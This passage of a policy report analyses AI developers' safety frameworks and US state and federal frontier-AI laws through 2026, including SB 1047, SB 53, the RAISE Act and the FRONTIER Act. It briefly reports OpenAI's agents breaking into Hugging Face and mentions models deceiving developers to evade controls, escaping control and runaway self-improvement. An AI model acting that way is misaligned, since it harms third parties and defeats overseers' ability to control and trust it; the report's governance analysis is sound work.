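The promise to match careful competitors can give them a reason to build safely. In the two-developer example, suppose A commits to building safely if B does and to skipping safety if B skips it. B can no longer get 10.25 by being the only one to skip safety. It gets 7 if it builds safely and 2.5 if it doesn't, so it builds safely. This works only if A can see what B is doing in time to respond and B believes that A will respond. The promise is also fragile with more than two developers. Anthropic's version requires strong evidence about all competitors at the frontier, so one careless or secretive company is enough to cancel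 it.

Google DeepMind has a broader version of the same condition. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework presents the safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and says the company's own adoption of them may depend on whether others do something similar, but it has no list of conditions like OpenAI's. Meta built the comparison with rivals into its thresholds. Under its February 2025 framework, a model crosses a threshold only if it would uniquely enable a catastrophe, so a competitor's release can take a Meta model out of the dangerous category without any change to the rules. Meta did promise to stop developing a model that reached its highest level of risk. xAI's framework of August 2025 relies more on test scores, including a requirement that the model lie less than half the time on a test of honesty, which is easy to check but also quite easy to meet.

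### The dispute over version 3.0

Anthropic's collective action argument has the same logic as the two-developer table, in which the company that builds safely alone ends up worst off. The argument's strength also depends on who would take the lead if Anthropic paused. If it were OpenAI or Google DeepMind, the loss to safety might be small, since both scored only slightly lower than Anthropic on the Future of Life Institute's 2026 safety index. The loss would be larger if it were xAI, which received a failing grade. Any developer can use the same argument, and if they all do, nobody pauses, even though each might be willing to pause if the others did.

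Anthropic's second defence was that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still unclear, partly because more powerful models had come out before such studies finished.

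Ambiguity about whether a model has crossed a threshold is a good reason to doubt that thresholds will persuade other companies and governments to act, which was one of Anthropic's original hopes for the policy. It is a weaker reason to drop a promise to pause. Anthropic added safeguards when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, and in principle it could have paused when unsure too. It presumably treated the two differently because a pause would cost more.

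In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objected that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Some of those people may work at Anthropic, since Dario Amodei, its chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits chose the company because it was known for some responsible practice. Mowshowitz also thought the new policy was built around flexibility, so its exact wording mattered less than what Anthropic chose to do.

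The research organisation GovAI was more sympathetic. Its *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concluded that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow in practice. GovAI valued the roadmap and the Risk Reports, although both rely largely on what Anthropic reports about itself. GovAI also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

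Both positions are reasonable. A false promise is worse than no promise, because governments and rivals may plan around it. But if Anthropic would not have kept its promise under pressure, the promise never supported coordination as well as it seemed to in 2023.

### Crossing the thresholds in 2026

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI tightened security, began monitoring all agentic use of Astra for dangerous actions, and paused internal uses of the model that did not yet meet the new requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first, and set out stronger safeguards for release.

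This was a real cost. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 percent. It was also less than a full halt. The framework required OpenAI to stop developing a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI paused only the work that fell short of controls it was introducing at the time. It had also expected to update the framework before any model got this far, but it was still rewriting it in August. (A separate Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, explains how its practices fit new laws.)

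OpenAI had reasons besides the framework to tighten security. Only weeks earlier, its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both that incident and Astra's test results as evidence of growing risk. It is hard to know how much the company would have done because of the framework alone.

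Anthropic twice adjusted the definition of its threshold for automated AI research during the year. One way to cross the threshold is for AI to make overall progress twice as fast as it would otherwise be. In April, Anthropic clarified that the pace of progress itself had to double, not just researchers' productivity. In July, it added in version 3.4 that the threshold would not be met if AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down, so that the overall pace stayed constant. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which would show up as acceleration. That is a fair point, but a company that redefines a threshold as it approaches it has a conflict of interest. The year's other revisions were mostly minor, apart from the trust's new powers over external review. In early December, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current.

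External review can test a developer's own risk assessment, as METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) did. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how the figures in the private version of the report implied that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, just short of 2. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold. Readers could not check for themselves because Anthropic had withheld some of the data, partly to avoid helping its competitors.

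On November 10, Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, and did not consider its newest released model to have met the threshold. Under the 2023 promise, a model capable of catastrophic harm would have required adequate safeguards or a pause. Under version 3.4, the next step is the company's own list of plans from the table, plus external review of any heavily redacted Risk Report. The promises about competitors could also apply for the first time, since they depend on highly capable models. Zinner notes that Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications".

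Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reported that the Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, condemned Anthropic that month for racing towards AI that can build its own successors. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic described this kind of self-improvement in its prospectus as its core business plan and warned that it would lose to its rivals without it. Mowshowitz also understood the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would bring in outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did.

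Amodei disagrees that Anthropic avoids sacrifices. He writes that it has often given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for its mission. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he disclosed a training delay at the end of November. The policy had allowed Anthropic to make such a choice but had not promised that it would.

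## Why was California's SB 1047 vetoed, and what did SB 53 keep?

OpenAI and Anthropic could loosen their safety frameworks because each company had written its own. California, where both have their headquarters, has tried to impose legal duties on frontier developers. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent disasters, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which mostly requires developers to publish and report what they do.

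Laws can impose substantive duties, which require developers to make a system safer or hold it back, and disclosure duties, which require them to publish or report something, such as a safety framework or an incident. Substantive duties matter more for coordination because they can place a large safety burden on every developer at once, whereas a developer can usually meet a disclosure duty by writing a document.

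### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing power. It also covered new versions of such models if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the operation thresholds.

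SB 1047 aimed to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also included mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from a model that did something criminal with little human oversight.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, write a safety protocol, and be able to shut the model down promptly. A full shutdown meant stopping training and every copy the developer controlled, but not copies other people had downloaded.

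Before releasing the model, or using it for anything except training and testing, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released or used the model. This was potentially the bill's most expensive duty, because it could have kept a finished product off the market. From 2026, the developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the audit.

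Under the bill, a court judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered, among other factors, how the developer's safety protocol compared with those of developers with similarly powerful models. If one company improved its safeguards, its rivals would have had a legal reason to catch up. The comparison was not conclusive, so a company could not have excused poor safeguards just by showing that everyone else's were equally poor. OpenAI's later clause about rivals has the opposite effect, because it lets the company do less when a competitor is careless.

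California's Attorney General could have sued for damages and for court orders. If a violation killed or injured someone, harmed property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power that trained the model, and 30 percent for later violations. For the cheapest models the bill covered, those penalties would have been about $10 million and $30 million. In the two-developer example, such lawsuits would have raised *h*, the loss that an unsafe design causes its own developer.

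### The lobbying and the veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. By then the industry had split. In a letter to Wiener on August 21, 2024, OpenAI argued that the bill would slow innovation and could drive engineers out of California. It said the federal government should regulate such risks instead. Wiener replied that leaving would not help, because the bill also applied to companies based outside the state.

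On the same day, Anthropic wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. In July it had offered to support the bill only if legislators amended it. The version Newsom received was already a compromise, with several of the changes Anthropic wanted, including limits on the state's power to sue before any harm had happened.

Meta and Google opposed SB 1047, while Elon Musk, who runs xAI, and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. The Chamber of Commerce was among the groups that urged a veto (Engadget, *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*). Eight of California's members of Congress also intervened against the bill, an unusual move on state legislation according to Pho (2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

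Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave three main reasons for the veto. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. It also applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of how people used it. Finally, Newsom wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do and how their abilities are developing. He worried about "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement", but agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He also thought a California-only law might be justified if Congress did nothing.

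Senator Scott Wiener complained that Newsom, in his veto message, faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. The two criticisms are compatible if Newsom wanted rules based on a system's actual risk instead of its size. But SB 53, which he signed, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, applies most of its duties only to companies with large revenues, and takes no account of whether customers use the model in high-risk settings such as hospitals. The bills differ far more in what they require of developers than in which models they cover. Newsom's objection to size thresholds therefore can't have been decisive, and the burden on developers probably mattered more than his message suggests.

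### The expert report

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate frontier models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, led the group. Its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), was published in June 2025 and recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". Under this approach, the state should let developers design their own safety practices, because they know the most about their models, but require them to disclose enough for others to check.

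*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes much of the experts' reasoning. The experts compared AI developers with tobacco companies, which had concealed what they knew about smoking and cancer. They wanted developers to report serious incidents and users to be able to report them voluntarily. They also wanted oversight of AI systems that a company uses only internally, because a capable system might deceive its developers before anyone outside has access to it. They advised against basing thresholds on a single measure and wanted policymakers to be able to replace the measure as well as adjust the number.

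### What SB 53 kept

In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53 to follow the report, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, exactly one year after the veto. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the California Governor's Office presented it as a way to both boost innovation and protect the public.

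The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. If the developer and its affiliates also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties. The law covers catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful oversight, or escapes control.

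The table compares the duties in the two bills. Most of those in the right-hand column apply only to large frontier developers.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Substantive: take reasonable care to prevent it | No duty |
| Release | Substantive: do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | No duty |
| Shutdown | Substantive: be able to stop training and every copy under the developer's control | No duty |
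| Safety plan | Disclosure: publish it. Substantive: make it good enough to meet the reasonable care standard, and follow it | Disclosure: publish it. Substantive: follow it |
| Security | Substantive: protect the model against theft and misuse | Disclosure: describe how the company protects unreleased weights |
| Testing | Substantive: assess the model for critical harms before use or release | Disclosure: summarise the risk assessments made under the company's own framework |
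| Internal use | Substantive: do not use a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Disclosure: send the state confidential summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months |
| Outside checks | Disclosure: publish a yearly independent audit | Disclosure: state how far outside evaluators took part |
| Incidents | Disclosure: report within 72 hours | Disclosure: report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
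| Whistleblowers | Disclosure: do not stop or punish employees, or contractors working on these risks, who report problems | Disclosure: do not stop or punish employees who report problems, if their job is to manage the risk of serious incidents |
| Providers of computing power | Substantive: identify customers who could train a covered model, and be able to cut them off | No duty |

SB 53 also requires developers to publish a transparency report with every new frontier model. Smaller frontier developers need only include basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large ones must also summarize their risk assessments and the results. Companies may publish the report as part of a system card, which many of them were already writing. Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for them.

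SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in one respect. The state can fine a company under SB 53 for failing to publish a document, whereas SB 1047 reserved its percentage penalties for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat.

The whistleblower protection is strong for the few people who have it. For instance, if an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But contractors and engineers outside the safety team do not have this protection. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the narrow scope to late amendments. "Illusion" is a little too strong, because other employees keep their ordinary right under California law to report legal violations. They are less protected if they report a danger that breaks no law.

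Legislators weakened SB 53 in other ways before it passed. According to the committee's analysis, they did this to address opponents' concerns. They dropped a requirement for independent audits that would not have started until 2030, although independent evaluation was a theme of the expert report. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. According to FPF's *California's SB 53*, they also removed the Attorney General's power to update the law's definitions.

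Anthropic supported the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which both represent technology companies, opposed it. Three other business groups opposed it unless legislators amended it further. Some of these opponents may not have had time to reconsider after the last amendments. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) also attributes the weakening to industry lobbying.

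### A framework that the company can rewrite

The one substantive duty that SB 53 kept is that a large developer must comply with its own framework. Among other things, the framework must explain how the company sets its risk thresholds, what safeguards it applies, and how it decides whether to release a model. The law does not set the thresholds or a standard for the safeguards, but the state can fine a company that breaks its own rules.

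SB 53 is still a real change from the voluntary commitments of 2023 and 2024, and it applies to companies that never signed them. It bars a company from making materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework, which should help developers such as Anthropic, whose restraint depends on what their rivals do. The help is limited because companies may redact documents to protect trade secrets and security.

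A company can also rewrite its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The change does not need state approval, and the new version can be less strict than the old one. A developer that wants to release a model its framework would block can therefore change the framework first and publish its justification later. The law would not have prevented a change like Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause, as long as the company published and justified it.

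The penalty may even discourage precise promises. A company that promises a specific test can be fined for skipping it, but it runs much less risk of a fine if it promises only to "assess risks appropriately."

### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the best-documented dispute so far is about this duty to follow a framework. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini and Nolan, 2026) describes an analysis that alleged at least three violations by OpenAI. The analysis came from the Midas Project, the watchdog group that had also checked the Seoul commitments. In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, OpenAI promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing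 a tier for any of them.

OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied. It said it had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices fit the regulations. But according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, which weakens this defence. SB 53 requires a company to summarise the assessments made under its own published framework. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said of the companies, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." The missing tiers look like a violation of that requirement, though only a court can decide that. Three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million, and assigning the tiers would also have cost little.

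SB 53's incident reporting failed a more important test in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI itself disclosed the attack, but the state said it did not meet the law's threshold for reporting, according to Pho. Three of the law's four kinds of critical incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, but only if the deception demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk.

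SB 1047 defined reportable incidents more broadly. They included a model acting without a user's request and critical failures of a developer's controls, if either demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face attack would probably have qualified, and OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report it. Wiener told Pho's newspaper, Mission Local, that Newsom should have chosen the original bill.

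There is little other evidence about compliance. The state's first summary of incident reports is not due until January 2027, and it will not name the companies.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53. The amendments they passed in early 2026 removed the ban and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

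New York did keep some stricter rules. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new state office will oversee them. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (Public.Law), large developers must file disclosure statements with the office, which can fine them $1,000 for each day they fail to do so, or $365,000 for a full year. The section takes effect in January 2027, so there is no record of compliance yet.

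### Whether stronger rules can follow

The outcomes in California and New York strongly support the view that rules pass only if they place little burden on developers. Both legislatures approved a ban on releasing dangerous models, but neither state has one. According to SB 53, publishing a framework was already standard practice among the major developers, so for them the law mainly added a modest penalty for not doing it. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from an advocacy group that wants stronger AI regulation, argues that "mere transparency is insufficient", given the growing evidence that AI could help people make biological weapons.

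The Senate votes complicate this view. SB 1047 passed the Senate by 30 to 9, and SB 53 passed it by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. Senators were about as willing to vote for SB 1047, the more demanding bill, as for SB 53. Some may have voted for SB 1047 because they expected a veto, but whether it became law still depended heavily on one governor, whose term ends in January 2027.

Others see SB 53 as a base for stronger rules. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) call it a "critical first step" that will produce evidence for later policies. They want California to strengthen independent evaluation, get more information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They are not entirely neutral, since Singer and Cuéllar worked on both this report and the one that inspired the law. But *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American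 Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, also supports starting with mandatory transparency, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Illinois has now become the third state to pass a law of this kind, although a federal law could still override all three.

SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, has only a weak mechanism for strengthening its rules. Every year from 2027, the California Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. Adopting those updates could change which companies the law covers, but any new duty would need another bill and a governor willing to sign it.

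The best evidence that such a bill could pass is that OpenAI asked California in August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it was the first major developer to do so. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or testing, make developers monitor them for serious incidents, and require better security throughout development. These duties would be substantive and would also bind OpenAI's rivals.

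However, OpenAI was already introducing stricter monitoring and security for its own models that month, so the law would have added little to its costs but raised those of any competitor that did less. A company in that position has a commercial reason to support regulation. This helps coordination, but only on measures the company already takes. The changes Constantin describes do not include a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk.

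## Has Congress bound all American developers at once?

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law imposing safety duties on frontier developers, although members of both parties had proposed several.

A national rule matters because it would place the same burden on every American rival. In the two-developer example, both developers build safely once each faces a penalty above 3.25 for an unsafe design, and Congress could set such a penalty for the whole country. SB 53 reaches companies outside California, but a state law is less secure because Congress can override it. States also lack the federal weapons laboratories and classified intelligence that help officials judge whether a model could be used to build a biological or nuclear weapon.

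### Attempts to stop states from regulating

The first federal measures would have lowered developers' costs. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state laws regulating AI, with no federal duties to replace them. Supporters, including Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, argued that companies could not both follow fifty sets of rules and stay ahead of China. State officials from both parties objected that the moratorium would leave their residents unprotected.

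Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, briefly agreed with Cruz on a five-year version, then withdrew. She said Congress should not block state protections until it had passed its own laws on children's safety and privacy online. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. That margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters also voted for removal once the compromise had collapsed. The vote still had a large effect, because the moratorium in its original form would have stopped California from enforcing SB 53, which Newsom signed that September.

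By November 2025, Republicans were looking for another way to pass preemption, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They failed to attach it to the annual defence bill, and President Trump then acted without Congress. His executive order of December 11, 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome, and states with such laws could lose some federal broadband money.

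The order put no cost on developers, and its power over states is disputed. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, and has contested every federal attempt to preempt them since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). States kept legislating after the order. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act later the same month, and Illinois passed its own law in 2026.

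### Audits in exchange for preemption

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the Great American AI Act in a 269-page discussion draft. It would have overridden some state laws and, in exchange, put federal duties on the largest developers.

The duties would have applied to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a requirement to publish a safety framework, much like the one in SB 53, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations. The audit requirement would have cost more. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), developers would have had to hire "independent verification organizations", private auditors licensed by the federal Center for AI Standards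 and Innovation (CAISI), to audit them twice a year and again whenever CAISI's director asked.

The auditors would have judged whether a company's framework was good enough and whether the company followed it, a check that SB 53 does not include.

In return, the draft would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, though they could still have regulated how people use the models. It would have overridden the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, along with a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. State attorneys general could have enforced the federal standards.

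Preemption drew most of the objections. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against it. Industry and labour groups also opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, and Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter".

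Some critics objected only to the draft's preemption. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought its preemption would make it do more harm than good.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the safety part of the draft and introduced it as the FRONTIER Act on July 23. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as SB 53, and sorts their developers into three tiers. The table is based on the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

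| Tier | Size over the previous three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish and follow a safety framework, and have an outside auditor check compliance every year |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also hire a licensed verification organization to judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

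Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. Three violations lasting 30 days could cost up to $90 million, compared with at most $3 million under SB 53. A company with billions in revenue could still afford that, but the fines get harder to ignore the longer a violation lasts.

Emergency orders could impose the largest burden on developers. If a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, so together they could stop a model for 135 days before the Secretary needed a fresh finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

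An emergency order would apply to one developer while its rivals carried on, so it would not spread the burden of safety as a common testing rule would. The threat of an order could still help coordination, because it would give every developer the same reason to build safely enough to avoid one.

For very large developers, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also defines acceptable mitigation as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. If a model had a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the expected loss would be $10 billion, so the model would pass if its expected benefits were $11 billion. This standard counts harm to outsiders, which developers tend to leave out of their own calculations, but a very profitable model could pass it while still being quite dangerous.

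Much would depend on the verifiers, whom developers would choose and pay. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, expects competition to improve their work, since no developer wants a verifier with a reputation for being slow or incompetent. But developers might prefer a lenient one. The bill tries to guard against this by making verifiers prove their independence from the industry. A verifier could also lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the developer had ignored its warning about the problem.

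The revision narrowed preemption to state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. This won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, endorsed the bill, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. King quotes Bullock calling the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* raised several remaining problems. The bill no longer limited preemption to three years, so states would lose these powers permanently. Preemption would also start immediately, although the market for verifiers would take years to set up. The bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations, and it let the company that wanted to sell a dangerous model make the first decision about releasing it.

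The severity of the timing problem depends on which state laws the bill would override. Trahan's summary describes a ban on "new substantive obligations", which King takes to mean new state rules. But the summary also names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as examples of what the clause targets. If the bill overrode those laws immediately, large developers might have no legal duty to publish a framework for up to a year, because the bill gives them that long to comply with the federal requirement.

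King points out a loophole that matters more for coordination. A company must pass both the revenue and the spending threshold to count as very large, so one that spent far more than $10 billion on research but had no revenue would avoid the strictest duties. It would also avoid the framework and the audits, because the middle tier requires revenue too. The government could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even if better algorithms made dangerous models cheaper to train.

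According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and it has not moved since. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026) describes a September letter in which Trahan, Obernolte and eight other members, including two more Republicans, urged House leaders to act. They called recent incidents involving advanced AI models "warning shots" and said committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan bills.

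### The case for one national standard

The sponsors wanted to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). King adds that contradictory state laws could force a company to build separate products for different states or leave some of them.

So far the state laws mostly duplicate each other. For example, New York's deadline for incident reports is usually shorter than California's, so a company that meets it will normally satisfy both. But duplication still takes up the time of safety staff who could be testing models. And if twenty more states pass laws, some may well conflict.

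There are better arguments for a national standard than reducing paperwork. The federal government can compare a model's answers with classified information about weapons, which California can't do, and it can more credibly order a company to stop. A federal rule would also remain in force if one governor changed position.

All of this supports a national minimum. It supports a national maximum only if differences between states do more harm than stricter state rules would prevent. Developers, however, find the maximum more attractive because it makes the cost predictable. Bullock would accept a maximum if the federal duties were strong enough and the preemption narrow enough, and that seems to me the right test for these bills.

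### The Senate talks

In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, Cruz and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar spent September negotiating a bill that could have cost developers more. Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that the bill would create a "duty of care" requiring companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. States would no longer be able to enforce their own laws on some of these risks.

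These duties resemble the ones that California dropped between SB 1047 and SB 53. Sen. Marsha Blackburn had already proposed a broader version. Her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* describes a duty to prevent foreseeable harm to users, which would cover everyday harms as well as disasters.

The negotiators disagreed about how far the bill should go and who should test the models. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted the national laboratories to test the most powerful models for their ability to help with cyberattacks and with biological or nuclear weapons. Cruz, who chairs the committee, described the bill's purpose more narrowly, as addressing biological and nuclear threats. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, identified testing as the main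 dispute and noted that the negotiators had published no text.

By September 29 the talks had stalled. Cruz said the committee could not take up a bill until after the election because "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement" (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

That same day, companies signed a new voluntary commitment at the White House, and Cruz blocked a separate bill by Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, that would have required 45 days of access to models before their release. Warner's bill is an example of a burden that is easier for developers to bear together. A developer that waits 45 days alone may lose customers to a faster rival, but if every developer waits, their models still come out in the same order.

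### Three separate disputes

Preemption was the most visible obstacle in Congress. It was the whole purpose of the 2025 moratorium and the main objection to the June draft. But it can't have been the only obstacle, because the FRONTIER Act narrowed preemption, gained supporters and still did not get out of committee.

Even if senators agreed on state laws, they could still disagree about who should test the models. The House bills rely on private verifiers, whereas Klobuchar and Cantwell wanted government experts involved. Private verifiers could probably expand faster, but they depend on developers for their income. National laboratories don't rely on that income and know more about weapons, but a queue for their tests could delay every release.

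Opposition to any substantive duty is harder to measure, because politicians who dislike a bill can let it wait. Thune and Cruz were willing to discuss a duty of care, so Republican leaders did not reject the idea outright. The administration preferred a lighter approach, and its June 2026 executive order made federal reviews of new models voluntary. The moratorium, which would have cost developers nothing, was the only measure described here to pass either chamber.

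Congress was also short of time. Rozen noted that the House planned to meet for only one week between mid-September and the election, and the Senate for three. Some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). But the FRONTIER Act had been before the House since July, so the calendar is only a partial excuse.

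### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers and will take control in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Trahan is already preparing to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act. On November 19 she released a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service.

Plans in the House would now keep state laws that are stronger than the federal rule. This would answer Carson's objection, because California could still go further than the federal standard. It would also remove much of what the June draft offered to companies and to Republicans who wanted uniform rules.

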